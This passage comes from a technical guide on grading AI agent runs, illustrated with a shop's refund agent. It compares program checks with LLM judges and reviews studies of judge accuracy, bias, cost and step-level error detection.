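The shop may also want to send a person the runs on which the judge is unsure. Subramanian tried something similar, sending a small judge's least confident verdicts to Opus 5.5. On one set of paired answers, sending 17% of them matched the 91.7% accuracy of Opus 5.5 alone. On a different set, with another small judge, the threshold chosen on a development sample sent no verdicts to Opus 5.5, and accuracy stayed at 82.0%, compared with 90.5% for Opus 5.5 alone. The shop would have to set its threshold using labelled runs of its own agent.

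### Choosing by type of output

The choice between a program and a judge depends mainly on whether success leaves a record and whether the test's author can say in advance what a correct result looks like.

1. If success leaves a record, such as a database row or a file, a program should read the record.
2. If there is no record but the correct answers are known, a program should compare the agent's answer with them, and a judge can review the rejections.
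3. If nobody can list the correct outputs but experts agree when they see one, use a judge with a rubric, and check it against the experts' labels.
4. If experts disagree even after discussing the rubric, a judge can't settle the question. The owner of the standard has to decide, or the evaluator should leave the criterion out of the score.

A *database change* is the easiest case for a program to grade. Anthropic gives the example of checking that an order exists in the database instead of trusting the confirmation page. Most wrong rejections happen because the check's author forgot an acceptable end state, so a judge is used to flag these missing states.

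For code, running the tests is better than asking a judge whether the code looks right. Anthropic reports that teams usually rely on unit tests for correctness and add a rubric for code quality. Tests can be wrong, as the SWE-bench audits found, but a judge should not pass code that fails them. Instead, the judge can flag a test that demands something the instruction never mentioned. A person then repairs the test, and the program regrades every saved solution.

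A *factual answer* has known content but no fixed wording. Requiring an exact match rejects the Acadia answer, while searching for the expected phrase accepts some wrong answers. An agent that writes "I can't refund the $54" would pass a search for "$54". *Surfer 2* (2025) replaced both kinds of check in WebArena with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. Voting removes some random variation, but five copies of one model probably share many mistakes. The agent's developers also changed the grader for their own agent, so its score is hard to compare with scores from the original grader.

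Cleaning up answers before comparing them is often enough for a program to grade them. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark of web agents, converts answers to a standard form, and its programs then agree with a judge 99.87% of the time. It keeps the judge for only two subjective goals. Because the programs were compared with a judge, not people, the two could share some errors, but the agreement suggests that the judge adds little on the other goals. The shop can make grading easier by including in the instruction a request to put the amount in a separate field.

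When a judge grades a factual answer, it should be given the correct answer. Subramanian tested a small model called Kev-4B on choosing the best of four answers, with and without a reference answer written by GPT-5.6. The reference raised accuracy from 45% to 80% on maths questions but lowered it from 45% to 28% on questions about following precise instructions, presumably because many different answers can follow an instruction correctly.

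A *long report*, such as the one on competitors' returns, needs both a program to check the facts in the answer key and a judge for the rest. In *ParaAgent* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 89% of verdicts about the quality of 100 answers, 83% about their faithfulness and 81% about their usefulness. The answers came from runs picked as good examples, so a judge that passed everything might also have agreed with people often. The shop would need to test its judge on bad reports before trusting it.

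A program can't grade the tone of a conversation, because there is no record or list of correct answers to check it against. It can count turns or find banned words, but only an LLM judge or a person can tell whether an apology fits the complaint. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each quality and letting each judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence. A person can grade those cases.

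### The refund task, criterion by criterion

Most of the shop's policy turns out not to need a judge.

| Criterion | Grader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One refund of the right amount, and no other change | Program; judge and person for rejections | Database before and after the run |
| Identity verified before the refund | Program | Times of the identity record and the refund |
| No refund after 30 days or for final-sale items | Program | Delivery date, sale status and refund table |
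| Requests over $100 passed to an employee | Program | Transfer record, and no refund by the agent |
| Customer explicitly confirmed the refund | Program, then judge | Order of messages, then their content |
| Refusal explained with the correct reason | Judge | Conversation, order and policy |
| No false claims or forbidden promises | Judge | Conversation, policy and database |
| Polite and clear tone | Judge, reported separately | Conversation |

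To check the confirmation, the program looks for any message from the customer between the agent's offer of $54 and the refund. If there is none, the customer can't have agreed to the offer, and the program fails the run without calling a judge. If there is one, a judge has to read it, because it might be "yes, please" or "what about the postage?" For the refund row, by contrast, the program can establish a pass but not a failure, so only the failures need checking.

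In refusal tasks, the confirmation doesn't apply, so the shop should skip that check instead of asking the judge to guess.

The shop should also avoid judged criteria it doesn't need. A run has to pass all the mandatory checks, so the judges' mistakes add up. If three judges each wrongly fail 5% of good runs, and their errors are independent, a good run passes all three only 86% of the time. The shop therefore reports tone as a separate score and leaves it out of the pass rate.

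## What makes a judge accurate or inaccurate

Four criteria in the refund suite still need a judge. How much the shop can trust that judge depends on the rubric, the evidence the judge sees, the model behind it, and whether a criterion has an answer that someone can look up. The Universal Verifier, a judge for agents that use websites, is a good first example because Rosset and colleagues tested changes to its design and its model separately.

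### How the Universal Verifier grades a run

One task was to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The Universal Verifier grades a run of such a task in seven stages, all of which use a language model.

1. A model writes the rubric from the task alone, without seeing the run. Here the criteria include identifying the product, finding it on Amazon and taking the purchase to the last point before it becomes binding.
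2. The model scores the rubric from the text of the agent's actions, without screenshots.
3. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the few best for each. Pages from the magazines go with the first criterion, and pages from Amazon with the others.
4. It notes what those screenshots show, and drops any criterion that turned out not to apply.
5. It scores the rubric again using this evidence. Where a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot counts.
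6. It searches the run for lasting changes that the user didn't request.
7. It decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

Scoring the rubric twice, first without the screenshots and then with them, helps catch invented claims. A model that sees the screenshots from the start may fill gaps in the agent's account and miss statements the agent had no basis for. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, an error few people would check for, when the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%.

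Matching screenshots to criteria matters more as runs get longer. The judge that comes with WebVoyager, an older web benchmark, receives all the screenshots at once, or only the last 30 if there are too many. It also receives the agent's final answer, but not its actions. WebJudge selects screenshots and reads all the actions, but it doesn't receive the final answer, so it can't detect when an agent found the right information but didn't report it. The Universal Verifier uses screenshots, actions and the final answer. It makes 65 model calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

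The search for side effects is a separate stage because nobody can list every side effect in advance. One task asked the agent to compare shipping options for a car part at two shops. The agent also put the part in the cart, and no criterion written from the task would have covered that.

The judge reports a process score and an outcome. The process score is the number of points the agent earned divided by the number available, counting only the criteria that applied. The outcome is a pass if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and a fail otherwise. If an agent is asked to buy a face wash that is out of stock and says so, it can earn full process points but still fails on the outcome, because the user didn't get the face wash. Small errors, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, don't cause a fail, but adding an extended warranty the user didn't ask for does.

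For the refund agent, the two scores would differ if the refund tool broke and the agent reported this honestly. The shop would count the run as a failure in its pass rate, but its developers would know to investigate the tool rather than the agent.

### Invented criteria and cascading penalties

A model that writes a rubric often adds requirements the user never stated. In one task, the agent had to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, and then songs on Spotify by any of the artists. An early version of the rubric included criteria for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent earned 5 of 9 points (56%), below the pass mark of 80%. After Rosset and colleagues told the model to include only what the task requires, those three criteria disappeared, and the same work passed with 5 of 6 points (83%).

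Cascading penalties arise when one criterion depends on another. One agent had to list the members of two boy bands and find the net worth of the one with the longest surname. It chose Timberlake, but Kirkpatrick is one letter longer. A rubric that scores the surname and the net worth separately could deduct points twice for this mistake. The Universal Verifier instead grades each criterion on the information the agent had at that step, so an agent that correctly looks up Timberlake's net worth loses points only for the surname. This is sensible for diagnosing the error, but the verdict on whether the run succeeded has to remain separate, since the user still gets the wrong person's net worth.

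Rosset and colleagues also found that when a model wrote and scored the rubric in one call, it produced criteria that suited what the agent had done, so the Universal Verifier writes the rubric first. The researchers attribute roughly half of the improvement in kappa to better rubrics, although they call this evidence anecdotal.

Rubrics written from a task description alone tend to be vague, so Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take almost the opposite approach in *SkillForgeBench*. A reference agent attempts each task twice, once with expert instructions for that kind of work and once without, and a model drafts criteria from the differences between the two runs. Two experts then split compound criteria, remove trivial ones and rewrite anything unclear.

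The two methods are compatible, because the risk comes from fitting the rubric to the run it will grade. Criteria drawn from a reference agent avoid this because they stay the same for every new agent, though they may favour agents that work in a similar way. The shop could do the same by drawing criteria from a comparison of a good refund run with a bad one, then having the head of customer service edit them.

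Li and colleagues report that two experts agreed on 95.9% of their ratings of the tasks and rubrics. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two ratings counted as agreeing if they were within one point of each other on a five-point scale. The average ratings were about 4.5, so even careless raters would often have agreed. The experts were also rating the quality of the rubrics, not the accuracy of the judge that applies them.

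### The design and the model both matter

Rosset and colleagues compared the three judges' verdicts with human verdicts on two sets of runs. In the table, false passes are the share of failed runs that the judge marked as successful, and missed successes are the share of successful runs that it marked as failed.

| Judge and model | Kappa, 140 runs | False passes | Missed successes | Kappa, 106 runs | False passes | Missed successes |
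|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa on both sets, but both comparisons favour it. Its developer had tuned it on the 140 runs, and the people who labelled the 106 runs had seen its verdicts first. Against the labels they gave without seeing its verdicts, its kappa was only 0.39. Rosset and colleagues report no such figure for the other two judges, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

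Upgrading only the model mostly made the older judges stricter. On the 140 runs, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 cut WebVoyager's false passes from 45% to 10% but raised its missed successes from 24% to 44%. WebJudge's error rates shifted the same way, and its kappa fell. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design.

A judge's accuracy depends on both its design and the model it runs on. On the 140 runs, the Universal Verifier's design raised kappa over the old design from 0.31 to 0.53 with GPT-4o, and from 0.43 to 0.68 with GPT-5.2. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 raised kappa by less, 0.12 with the old design and 0.15 with the new one. This rough comparison suggests that the design contributed more to overall agreement. The model did more to eliminate false passes. The new design reduced the share of failed runs that the judge passed from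 45% to 36% with GPT-4o, and switching to GPT-5.2 reduced it to zero.

GPT-4o marked 34% of the failed runs as passes even with a rubric written by GPT-5.2, so its weakness was probably in applying the rubric. A team can't expect to fix a weak judge just by having a strong model write its rubric.

The five later models, starting with o3, differed mainly in strictness. GPT-5.1 missed 15% of the successes and passed 17% of the failures, while GPT-5.2 missed 28% of the successes and passed no failures. Their kappas ranged from 0.68 to 0.72, but kappa varied from 0.64 to 0.71 between repeated tests with identical prompts, so the differences are too small to rank the models.

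A judge that is more accurate on individual runs can still give a worse estimate of the success rate. The published error rates imply that 81 of the 140 runs (58%) succeeded. The Universal Verifier, which is more accurate on individual runs, would report about 40%, and WebVoyager's original judge about 63%. The older judge gets closer only because its false positives and false negatives mostly cancel out.

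The 106 runs included only about 18 successes, so the 31% of successes that the judge missed amounts to five or six runs. Having so few successes also makes precision poor. The judge passed only 8% of the failures, but there were so many failures that they made up more than a third of the runs it passed.

The choice of judge also affects comparisons between agents. On WebVoyager's own tasks, the benchmark's judge passed 74.6% of the runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent, and 90.6% of those by an agent using GPT-5. The Universal Verifier passed 37.9% and 71.0%, respectively. Switching judges roughly doubled the gap between the agents, from 16 to 33 percentage points.

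### Giving the judge a reference

The Universal Verifier has to determine itself what a correct result would be. A reference removes much of that work. Chong and colleagues use their one-sentence subgoals, which they call *grading notes*, as references. For a note such as "Agent should enable Wifi", the judge only has to check whether the agent enabled Wi-Fi, not whether that was the right solution.

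How much a reference helps depends on whether it covers the acceptable answers. In Subramanian's tests, a reference answer made a small judge much better at grading maths but worse at grading responses to instructions that many answers could satisfy. For the 45-day kettle, a good reference would be "The agent must say that the item arrived more than 30 days ago". A full sample reply would be worse, because the judge might mark down a correct refusal for being worded differently.

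A judge can also ignore its reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions from four datasets. They replaced each correct reference answer with a wrong one and told the judges to grade by the reference they received. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for instance, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. Each judge then graded one answer that matched the new reference and one that matched the original. A judge that followed its instructions would accept the first and reject the second.

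On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with the original reference answers to 49.8%, no better than chance, when they were replaced with wrong ones. Across the judges, the most common serious error was rejecting an answer that matched the reference. The drop nearly disappeared when the wrong reference was the same wrong answer the judge itself had given. The judges could therefore compare an answer with a reference, but they gave too much weight to what they had learned in training.

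Newer models do better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. Reasoning before the verdict also seems to help. On the science questions, a version of Qwen3 trained to reason fell to 85.2%, while the ordinary version fell to 49.3%. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or gave more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

These tests used short factual questions, so the rates may differ for agent runs. But a shop's policy can easily conflict with what a model has learned about shops in general. Many retailers accept late returns of faulty goods, for example, and a judge might excuse an agent that accepted one against the written policy. The shop can test for this by changing the limit to 17 days in a copy of the policy and having the judge grade a refund made on day 20. If the judge still passes the refund, it isn't applying the policy strictly enough.

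Many published answer keys have contained errors. A judge should still grade by the reference and report any apparent error separately, so that a person can repair the task. If the judge silently overrides a faulty reference, the score will mix two standards and the reference will stay in the suite.

### Repeatability, agreement and bias

Running a judge twice on the same outputs reveals random variation in its verdicts, but not mistakes it makes every time. A team without human labels therefore can't use this check to establish that the judge is accurate.

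Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their average scores correlated with human scores at only 0.275 and 0.340. Disagreement among the nine human annotators can't explain the low correlations, because their scores correlated with each other at 0.967. Both models also scored too high, by 23 and 10 points on average. Larger judges are probably more accurate, but getting the same scores from them on repeated runs wouldn't prove that.

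Variation between repeats is still a useful warning, and Chong and colleagues use it to pick out subgoals that need a closer look. They also describe a judge whose verdicts never vary as highly confident, which is reasonable as long as confidence isn't mistaken for accuracy.

Agreement between different judges is somewhat better evidence, but models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs.

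| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with each other as much as the people agreed with each other, but the judges agreed much less with the people. You couldn't detect this gap by measuring only how much the judges agreed with each other.

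Averaging more judges can't remove an error they share. Suppose each judge correlates with a person at *a* and with every other judge at *b*, and all the judges use a similar range of scores. The average of m judges then correlates with that person at

a × √(m / (1 + (m − 1) × b))

With the figures for linguistic acceptability, one judge reaches 0.21, five reach 0.30, and an unlimited number would reach only 0.35, about the same as one extra person. An unlimited panel of people would reach 0.60. The shop would gain more from having a second employee label some runs than from adding more judges of the same kind.

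Some biases appear only when a judge compares two answers, as the shop might do with research reports. *Position bias* means favouring an answer because of its place in the prompt. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) gave a small Qwen2.5 model pairs made of a good answer and a damaged copy, and showed each pair in both orders. In English, the model chose the good answer 81.5% of the time, and putting it first helped by only seven points on average. But swapping the order changed the verdict in 37% of pairs. Some changes favoured the first position and others the second, so they largely cancelled out in the average. The shop should run each comparison in both orders and treat a reversal as a tie.

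*Length bias* means favouring longer answers that are no better. When KC padded answers with repeated sentences, the judge preferred the padded version in 7.5% of comparisons in English and 25% in Hindi. Each language had only 40 comparisons, so the exact rates are uncertain. Length could also affect a judge that grades one run at a time, for example if a run with more lookups seems more careful.

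### Damaging a good run in one place

KC's damaged answers show how to test a judge without labelling hundreds of runs. If the original is good and the change makes it worse, the tester already knows which should win. KC also defines nine changes for agent trajectories:

- changing the value of an argument in a tool call
- replacing one tool with another
- inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist
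- removing a required argument
- adding a meaningless argument
- removing an intermediate step
- altering the result a tool returned
- cutting the run off halfway
- repeating steps to make the run longer

KC reports results only for text, so how well judges detect these changes in agent runs remains an open question.

The shop's judge grades one run at a time, so the test needs a small adaptation. The shop takes a good run of the kettle task, confirms that the judge passes it, then changes one thing in the run and has the judge grade it again. Without the first check, a judge that fails every run would appear to catch every fault.

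| Change to the good run | Correct verdict | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the customer's "yes, please" | Fail | Missing consent |
| Move the "yes" to before the agent states the amount | Fail | Consent to an unknown amount |
| Change "$54" to "$64" in the closing message | Fail | False claims |
| Add a promise of a free replacement lid | Fail | Forbidden promises |
| Repeat the order lookup twice | Pass | Length |
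| Reword the greeting | Pass | Irrelevant wording |

Suppose the shop does this with 20 good runs. The judge fails 19 of the 20 versions with no "yes", but only 7 of the 20 where the "yes" comes too early. The 65% average would hide that the judge checks for the word but ignores its place in the conversation. The shop can add a rule to the rubric about when the "yes" must come and repeat the test on fresh runs, in case the new wording only fits the old examples.

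Changing a run doesn't always make it worse. Removing an intermediate step might delete a lookup the agent never needed, and a tool might ignore a meaningless argument. Someone who knows the policy has to confirm that each changed run should fail.

The change can also leave clues that a real failure wouldn't. If the shop changes the order number in a refund call but keeps the tool's old reply, the trajectory will show a request for one order and a receipt for another. A judge could spot the mismatch without knowing which order was right. Restarting the run from the changed call gives a trajectory that is wrong but consistent. For the deleted "yes", the shop can make two versions, one where the agent still thanks the customer for confirming and one where it doesn't. The first also tests whether the judge accepts the agent's claim that the customer confirmed.

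Damaged runs can't replace labelled failures, because they contain only the faults somebody thought to plant, and those are often easier to see than real ones. KC's list, for instance, doesn't include failing to notice a cheaper car further down a page of search results. A judge that misses planted faults is unsuitable, but one that catches them all still needs testing on real runs.

### Phone tasks and research proposals

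Some agent judges now agree very closely with people. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on requests that leave details out, such as booking the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The agent must infer the restaurant from the user's history and ask for the time and the number of guests. On 100 runs, the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with people on 95.7% of individual criteria (kappa 0.89) and 97% of whole-task verdicts (kappa 0.94).

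The second figure is not lower than the first, even though each task has about five criteria and the agent must meet all of them. If the judge's errors were independent, about 20% of runs would contain at least one. But an error doesn't always change a run's result. Most runs fail, and a run that fails on two criteria still fails if the judge gets one of them wrong. The errors may also cluster in a few difficult runs.

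Judging research gives a very different result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between the two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. If the first and second proposals win equally often, those figures correspond to kappas of about 0.2 and 0.54. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could be from about 50% to 70%, so the model may have been little better than guessing.

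One likely reason for the gap is that the phone judge is given the answer. It receives the user's profile, the details hidden from the agent and a rubric that two rounds of human reviewers have checked. It only has to check whether the booking is for the right restaurant, time and number of guests. The people who checked its verdicts used the same rubric, so the high kappas show that the judge applies the rubric much as people do, but not that the rubric captures everything a user would want. The Universal Verifier, which writes its own rubric and has no answer key, falls between the two, with kappas of 0.58 and 0.64.

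Mukherjee and colleagues provide the best evidence that checkable criteria help judges agree with people. They used the same judges, answers and human raters for every criterion, so differences between judges or between raters can't explain the results. On task quality, the only criterion with requirements that a rater could verify, agreement between judges and people reached 88% of the agreement between two people. It reached only 66% on hallucinations and 58% on linguistic acceptability. The comparison was limited to text answers and a single checkable criterion.

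Disagreement among experts explains another part of the gap. If people match the labels only 77% of the time, we shouldn't expect a model to reach 97%. But disagreement can't explain why the best model scored 17 points below people.

A judge may also reward a plan for being well explained. Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied agents that choose chemistry experiments to identify a hidden reaction mechanism. Two judges scored the agents' reasoning. When the researchers told the agents to follow four explicit reasoning steps, the scores for predicting experimental results rose for all nine agents. But none became detectably better at identifying the mechanism, with changes ranging from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 4.5. The judges saw the reasoning, but not how informative each experiment turned out to be. Someone judging a research proposal before the work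 begins lacks the same information.

Kuroki and colleagues also compared the judges with two chemistry experts on 60 pieces of reasoning. The judges' average scores for ten agents correlated with the experts' at 0.86 and 0.92 on prediction quality, and at 0.82 and 0.58 on experimental design. With only ten agents, the 0.58 is compatible with anything from no correlation to a strong one, so the difference could be chance and doesn't establish that design is harder to judge.

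Other explanations remain untested. The experts may know which research ideas have already failed, the proposals in a pair may be nearly equal in quality, or choosing between two texts may be harder for a model than checking one criterion at a time. Comparing iPrefBench with TASTE can't separate these explanations, because the two tests differ in all these ways at once. A better experiment would have the judge score the phone runs without the hidden details. If its kappa fell from 0.94 to around 0.6, those details would account for most of its advantage over the Universal Verifier. Researchers could also turn the experts' reasons into a rubric and test it on new pairs of proposals.

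Of the shop's four judged criteria, the reason for a refusal is most like the phone tasks, because the shop can give the judge the correct reason for each task. Consent is nearly as easy to check once the rubric defines it. False claims are harder, since a conversation can contain many statements and the judge has to find the evidence for each. Tone has no reference answer, so the shop should expect the weakest agreement on it and first measure how often two of its own employees agree on tone.

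## The cost, delay and accuracy of judging every step

The shop can have its judge grade a whole run or each of the run's 12 steps. Grading each step helps a developer see where a run went wrong, but it can add calls and waiting time, and it gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

The most detailed measurements of this trade-off come from computer-use tasks, where runs are much longer than the shop's. For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 305 tasks on Linux desktops, such as producing a spreadsheet, a report and a slide show from the same figures. A run averages 55 steps, and a task has about nine subgoals to complete in order. For each step, people recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible in the environment, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. This produced 67,264 labels, four for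 each of about 16,800 steps. Labeling one task took 5 to 20 hours, so few teams could repeat this after every change to an agent.

### Three ways to arrange the calls

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried three designs for a judge that would replace the labellers.

With *one call per step and subgoal*, the judge sees one step and answers whether the agent was working on one subgoal. A run with 55 steps and nine subgoals needs about 500 of these calls, plus up to three follow-up calls for each subgoal that a step targets. The 500 calls don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel.

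Anotherाapproach is to call the judge once per step and show it that step, the full list of subgoals and its own earlier answers. The judge then picks the step's subgoal from the list. This takes only 55 calls, but each has to wait for the one before. The memory of earlier answers enforces the order of the subgoals, since a step may only continue the last subgoal or start the next. It can also spread a mistake, because a judge that moves on to subgoal 4 too early can't go back to subgoal 3.

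Wang, Zhang and colleagues judged each run in a single call. The judge received every step and screenshot together and returned a list with one entry per step. Some requests reached 500 megabytes, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted them.

The whole-run call averaged 144,566 input tokens (the word fragments and image pieces that providers charge for), or about 2,600 per step. One call per step and subgoal would send each step nine times, or about 1.3 million tokens in total. One call per step sends each step once, so it uses only slightly more input than the whole-run call. The published totals imply a price of $4 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models tested. At that price, the input for one run costs about $5.30 with a call per step and subgoal, and about 60 cents with either of the other designs.

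A judge often needs the earlier steps to assess the current one. If each call includes all the steps so far, judging a run of k steps one at a time uses (k + 1) / 2 times as many step tokens as judging the whole run in one call. For 55 steps, that is 28 times as many, which costs about $16 per run. Providers usually charge less for repeated input, which would reduce the difference.

The delays can be estimated from other measurements. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) timed judges on short texts, and GPT-5.6 Sol took a median of 1.74 seconds per verdict with little reasoning. At that speed, 55 calls in sequence take about a minute and a half. Hundreds of parallel calls take as long as the slowest one, and one in 20 GPT-6 Astra calls took longer than 3.86 seconds. The whole-run judge spends most of its time writing. At 100 tokens per second, GPT-5.6 Sol would take about two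 minutes per task at its highest reasoning setting, where it wrote 12,004 tokens, and about 20 seconds with no reasoning, where it wrote 2,069. Screenshots would make all these calls slower.

For the refund suite, the table assumes that the policy and rubric take 1,500 tokens, each step takes 500, and each verdict takes 100 output tokens. It also assumes GPT-5.6 Sol's prices and two seconds for a short call.

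| Design | Calls for 200 runs | Price | Delay per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per run | 200 | $11 | 12 seconds |
| One call per step, with earlier verdicts | 2,400 | $24 | 24 seconds, in sequence |
| One call per step, with all earlier steps | 2,400 | $50 | 2 seconds, in parallel |
| One call per step and subgoal (four subgoals) | 9,600 | $96 | 2 seconds, in parallel |

These prices would matter little to a team that tests its agent once a week, but they would matter if it judged every real conversation. In either case, the team should first find out how accurate the judge's verdicts on individual steps are.

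### Accuracy and price

Wang, Zhang and colleagues score each kind of step label with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". Only 10.6% of steps complete a subgoal, so a judge that never reported a completion would be right 89% of the time but have a macro-F1 of about 47. The table shows the judges' results with the most reasoning and with none. The "final status" column is the share of subgoals that the judge correctly marked as completed or not completed by the end of the run.

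| Judge | Feasible | Progress | Completed | Final status | Price per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.6% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, most reasoning | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 94.1% | 82 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, none | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 83.8% | 62 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, most reasoning | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 93.9% | 51 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, none | 65.2 | 67.6 | 82.8 | 91.5% | 31 cents |
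| GPT-5.6 Luna, most reasoning | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 91.2% | 5 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | 58.9 | 53.6 | 81.2 | 84.3% | 3 cents |

Judging all 305 tasks cost between $9.53 and $249.60. The best judge overall, Sol with the most reasoning, came close to people at recognising completed subgoals but was much worse at recognising progress and feasibility. The completion score somewhat overstates its ability, because it includes only steps for which the judge answered the three earlier questions correctly. But the score for final status has no such condition, and the judge was only 1.5 points behind people on it.

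Feasibility is difficult to judge because a menu option that seems to be missing may only be hidden. People also agreed less on feasibility and progress than on the other labels, but they still scored above 90, so ambiguity explains only part of the gap. The judge also overestimated feasibility. It labeled the subgoal infeasible on 5.1% of steps, while people did so on 15.3%, so it caught at most about a third of the steps people labeled infeasible. Without reasoning, the same model applied that label on 9.7% of steps, so reasoning made this error worse.

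Reasoning was worth paying for when judging completion. With Sol, it raised the share of correct final statuses from 83.8% to 94.1% and added 20 cents per task to the 58 cents that reading the run costs with or without reasoning. But a little reasoning isn't reliably better than none. Terra's completion score was 82.8 without reasoning and 80.0 at the low setting.

Larger models mostly improved the progress score. At the highest reasoning setting, moving from Luna to Terra multiplied the price by ten and raised the progress score from 52.8 to 69.2, but the share of correct final statuses rose by only 2.7 points. Moving from Terra to Sol raised the price another 60% and added 0.2 points. A team that only needs to know which subgoals an agent completed should probably use the smallest model with the most reasoning, at 5 cents per task. If the team needs to know whether each step was useful,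 even the judge that costs 82 cents per task is a poor substitute for people.

### How step errors add up

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags at least one step of a sound run with k steps is

1 − 0.95^k

which is 46% for the refund agent's 12 steps and 94% for 55 steps. If the shop wants to wrongly flag only 5% of sound runs, the rate per step has to fall to 0.43% for 12 steps and 0.09% for 55.

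A 5% false-alarm rate is realistic. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang et al., 2026) tested judges on 5,634 computer-use steps that people had labelled, about 500 of them wrong. The best judge found 43% of the wrong steps, and 48.7% of its flags were correct, so it flagged about 4% of the sound steps. The researchers deliberately kept hard runs, so the judge might do better on ordinary ones.

The independence assumption is less realistic. If the judge's false alarms are packed into as few runs as possible, it flags 5% of sound 12-step runs. If no run contains more than one, it flags 60%. The actual rate is probably below 46%, because one error by the judge can affect many steps. A judge that wrongly counts the refund window from the order date, for example, may flag every later step in the run. If the judge flags 30% of steps in a tenth of the runs and 2.2% in the rest, which still averages 5%, it flags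 31% of sound 12-step runs and 74% of sound 55-step runs. Clustered false alarms fail fewer sound runs, but still too many for "any flagged step fails the run" to be a usable rule.

A judge's errors may also recur whenever the agent repeats a task. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) measured how strongly outcomes depend on the task in 67,074 coding runs on 6,306 tasks. The result was 0.80, on a scale where 1 means that all runs of a task end the same way. The study measured the agents' success rather than a judge's errors, but a judge confused by a task's wording would presumably be confused in every run of it. Twenty runs of the kettle task therefore provide much less information about the judge than one run each of 20 tasks.

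The shop also can't assume that a second judge will remove most of the false alarms, because judges can repeat each other's mistakes. If their errors were independent, two judges that each wrongly flag 5% of steps would both wrongly flag only 0.25%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the most confident errors of Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability without writing any text. Other judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. These were rubric verdicts on essays, chats and answers, so the figure for agent steps could differ.

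Errors also compound when a judge checks subgoals. OSWorld-Pro ranks agents by the share of tasks in which they completed every feasible subgoal. If the judge is right about 94.1% of subgoals and its errors are independent, it judges all nine subgoals in a task correctly only 58% of the time. Its errors probably cluster here too, which would raise that figure, since missing one subgoal makes the later ones look incomplete. But the four leading agents scored between 75.7% and 77.7%, and the judge isn't accurate enough to rank agents that close together. It is better suited to partial credit, since its estimate of the share of subgoals completed was off by an average of 7 points per task, compared with 4 for people.

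The safest approach is to measure false alarms per run, by taking runs that people have found sound and counting how many the judge flags. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sets its alarm this way and requires several warnings before stopping a run. If the judge wrongly flagged each sound step 5% of the time, independently of the others, requiring two flags in a 12-step run instead of one would cut false alarms from 46% of sound runs to 12%, and requiring three would cut them to 2%. Requiring several flags works for an agent stuck in a loop, which produces many bad steps, but it would miss a refund issued without consent, because that is a single step.

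### Finding the step that went wrong

To find out why a run failed, a developer looks for the *decisive error*, the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Judges used to be very poor at this kind of search. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labelled 841 errors in 148 trajectories, and the best model at the time scored only 11% when asked to give both the type and the location of each error.

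In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures for eight methods. They tested the methods on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and on 300 text runs from its successor, Who&When Pro, whose makers planted errors in the runs. The table shows results with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within three steps | Who&When Pro, exact step |
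|---|---|---|---|
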